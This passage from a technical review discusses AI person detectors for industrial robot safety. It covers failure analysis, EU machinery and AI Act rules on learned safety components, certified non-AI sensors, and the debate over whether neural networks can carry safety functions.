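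The team sorted the dangerous misses into three groups. For people hidden from one camera, they rely on the other two. For people in unusual poses, they chose the motion detector. For people whose appearance is unexpected, such as someone in a fire protection suit, they suggest more varied training data and methods that help a network adapt to new conditions. Each of these changes requires another round of the process.

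Run-time monitoring has only a small part in the study. A body-part monitor that Fraunhofer IKS had developed earlier was one possible way to deal with hidden people, but the team chose extra cameras for the first version. The process also includes continuous monitoring after deployment, which the study leaves out. This omission is significant because the method depends on finding unknown weaknesses, and some will appear only in operation.

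The practical lessons are more convincing than the nine-frame calculation. Kurzidem and colleagues found that average scores can hide dangerous errors, so they recommend that developers count the people missed and look at the images. They also recommend testing general properties in addition to error rates, such as whether a tiny amount of image noise causes almost no new errors. Much of the work is still manual, including writing the operational design domain and inspecting failures frame by frame.

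### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It applies to anyone who sells machinery in the EU and to a plant that builds a robot cell for its own use. It exempts machines built for temporary research use in laboratories.

Under the regulation, software can be a safety component if a company sells it separately, it has a safety function and its failure would endanger people. A monitor that a supplier sells for stopping robots near workers would fit this definition, but one that only prevents wasted grasps generally would not.

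The strictest procedure applies to a short list of products in Part A of the regulation's first annex. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that these products need assessment by a third party. Two entries concern safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for separate safety components and the other for systems built into a machine. For built-in systems, the third party assesses only the learned system, not the whole machine.

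It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that no longer learns once it is in use. On a narrow reading, such a network does not evolve, so the entries would not apply. Intertek (2025), a testing company, counts training as a form of evolution and so includes networks that developers freeze afterwards. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in this reading, but the uncertainty is a good reason for manufacturers to ask early whether the entries apply.

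For a person detector sold as a separate component, the answer may make little difference at first. Part B of the same annex lists "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Manufacturers can assess these devices without a third party only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that carry a legal presumption of conformity, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none for AI are available under the regulation yet. A frozen person detector would therefore probably need third-party assessment on either reading. The wording matters more when a manufacturer builds a frozen network into its own robot, because the Part B entry may not apply there.

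The regulation's rules for control systems also require protective devices to "remain fully effective or give a stop command", which is close to the purpose of a perception monitor. The machine must not change its own settings in a way that could create a hazard. A system that automatically reduced its safety margins after a few weeks of small errors could break this rule, even if the statistics behind the reduction were sound.

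The law is less clear about whether retraining counts as a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that makes certain further protective measures necessary, such as new guards or devices that require changes to the safety control system. If a plant retrained a detector and made it worse at finding people behind pallets, the plant and the authorities could still disagree about whether this was a substantial modification. The original manufacturer has to include any planned evolution of the system in its risk assessment.

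### The AI Act and the gap until 2028

Until July 2026, machinery with AI safety components was also due to come directly under the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and leaves only a few provisions of the AI Act applying directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own rules on high-risk AI in other products will now apply from that date too, a year later than first planned. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the machinery change in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* as a late and contentious amendment.

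The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data quality, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also reflect its rules on monitoring products in use and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission carries all of these rules over, a manufacturer will need field evidence that its detector still works, and a monitor's logs could help provide it.

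For more than 18 months after January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will apply without these additions. Its general safety requirements will cover AI in the meantime, and manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. But delays in preparing those standards are one of the reasons given in the Omnibus for postponing the high-risk rules, so this option may not help much at first.

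Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. The Machinery Regulation partly covers this case by requiring self-evolving systems that operate with some autonomy to record data about safety-related decisions, which must be kept for a year. However, the records serve only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. This rule does not give the driver or a safety representative a right to see them.

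Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude systems such as AI-supported braking. The Omnibus has already changed the AI Act's definition. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that only assist the user, improve performance or automate work do not count. A supplier might therefore describe a perception monitor as a productivity tool, but the definition would still cover the monitor if its failure endangered people.

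### What has passed certification

Two certified products from 2026 use light and ultrasound, respectively, to detect people near robots. McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, describes Sensory Robotics' SR-1, a PL d-rated system that replaces fences with a safety PLC (an industrial controller designed for safety functions) and time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance by timing reflected light. Begg (2026), in *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, describes a sensor that locates objects in three dimensions by their echoes.

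Both products measure where things are, so they can protect a person without recognising one. Conventional logic is enough for this, because the robot can stop whenever anything comes closer than a set distance. Neither product is publicly known to depend on a neural network for its safety function, and no AI person detector appears to be certified to stop an industrial robot. Kurzidem and colleagues write that technical and legal difficulties still keep AI out of safety-critical industrial uses.

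A sensor's certificate covers only part of the stop function, so engineers add the dangerous failure rates of the sensor, the controller and the robot's own stop function. If the sensor contributes 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours and the robot's own stop function 0.6, each is within PL d, but their total of 1.1 is above the PL d limit of 1. The engineers who build the cell must also calculate the separation distance and check that no pallet or machine blocks the sensor's view.

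These products suit the layered design described earlier, in which the manufacturer does not have to certify the network. The drawback is that the robot may stop for every trolley that enters the zone.

### Can a learned component carry the safety function?

*Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* argues, for two reasons, that AI cannot yet do so. Atsushi Oshiro and Josep Plassa, who wrote the paper, work for Omron, which makes robots and safety equipment.

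One difficulty is that engineers cannot tell whether an AI system is working normally. With conventional redundancy, two channels receive the same input, and different outputs reveal a fault. Oshiro and Plassa say this fails for AI because the same input can produce different outputs. They add that faults deep inside a network are hard to find, and that an ensemble of models that vote on an answer may give a different result after one model fails.

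This argument is weaker than it looks, because a trained network with fixed weights can give the same output for the same input every time if engineers control the software and hardware it runs on. They can then detect computer faults in the usual way, by comparing the outputs of two copies. Some methods, such as dropout during operation, add randomness, but a safety function does not need them. The harder problem is that a network can fail to detect a person even when it is running without any fault.

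They also argue that functional safety calculations assume a constant failure rate during a component's useful life, whereas a network's error rate depends on what its camera sees and can change from day to day. A good result on a test set is therefore a single sample from one point in time. In the lighting scenario from Negri's warehouse analysis, for example, the failure rate from the original tests no longer applies, even though no component has broken.

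Oshiro and Plassa conclude that AI should for now be used only to improve productivity in systems that have no safety role. Bearman reaches a similar conclusion about warehouse robots.

Researchers who favour a statistical approach reply that engineers already accept hardware, such as relays, that fails rarely enough, without proof that it will never fail. Thumm and colleagues applied this reasoning to predictions of human movement and calculated a PFH_D within the PL d range. On this view, a network can make errors and be hard to explain, provided that its dangerous errors are rare enough under stated conditions.

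The dispute is largely about whether those conditions will hold in the plant. For a relay, they are fairly easy to state and check, such as limits on current and temperature. For a person detector, they include clothing, posture, light and anything that might hide a worker, and no instrument measures all of these. A run-time monitor could help by reporting when the robot has left its operational design domain. But the statistical argument then depends on the monitor detecting the changes that matter, and in published tests many errors occur in images that look ordinary.

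Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that even a sound statistical bound would meet only one of the requirements of ISO 13849-1. Engineers could provide much of the hardware redundancy that their system lacks by adding a second computer and a second set of cameras. Assessors would still need guidance on whether to accept a measured error rate where the standard calls for a specification. TS 22440 and the Commission's new requirements may provide that guidance, but both are unfinished.
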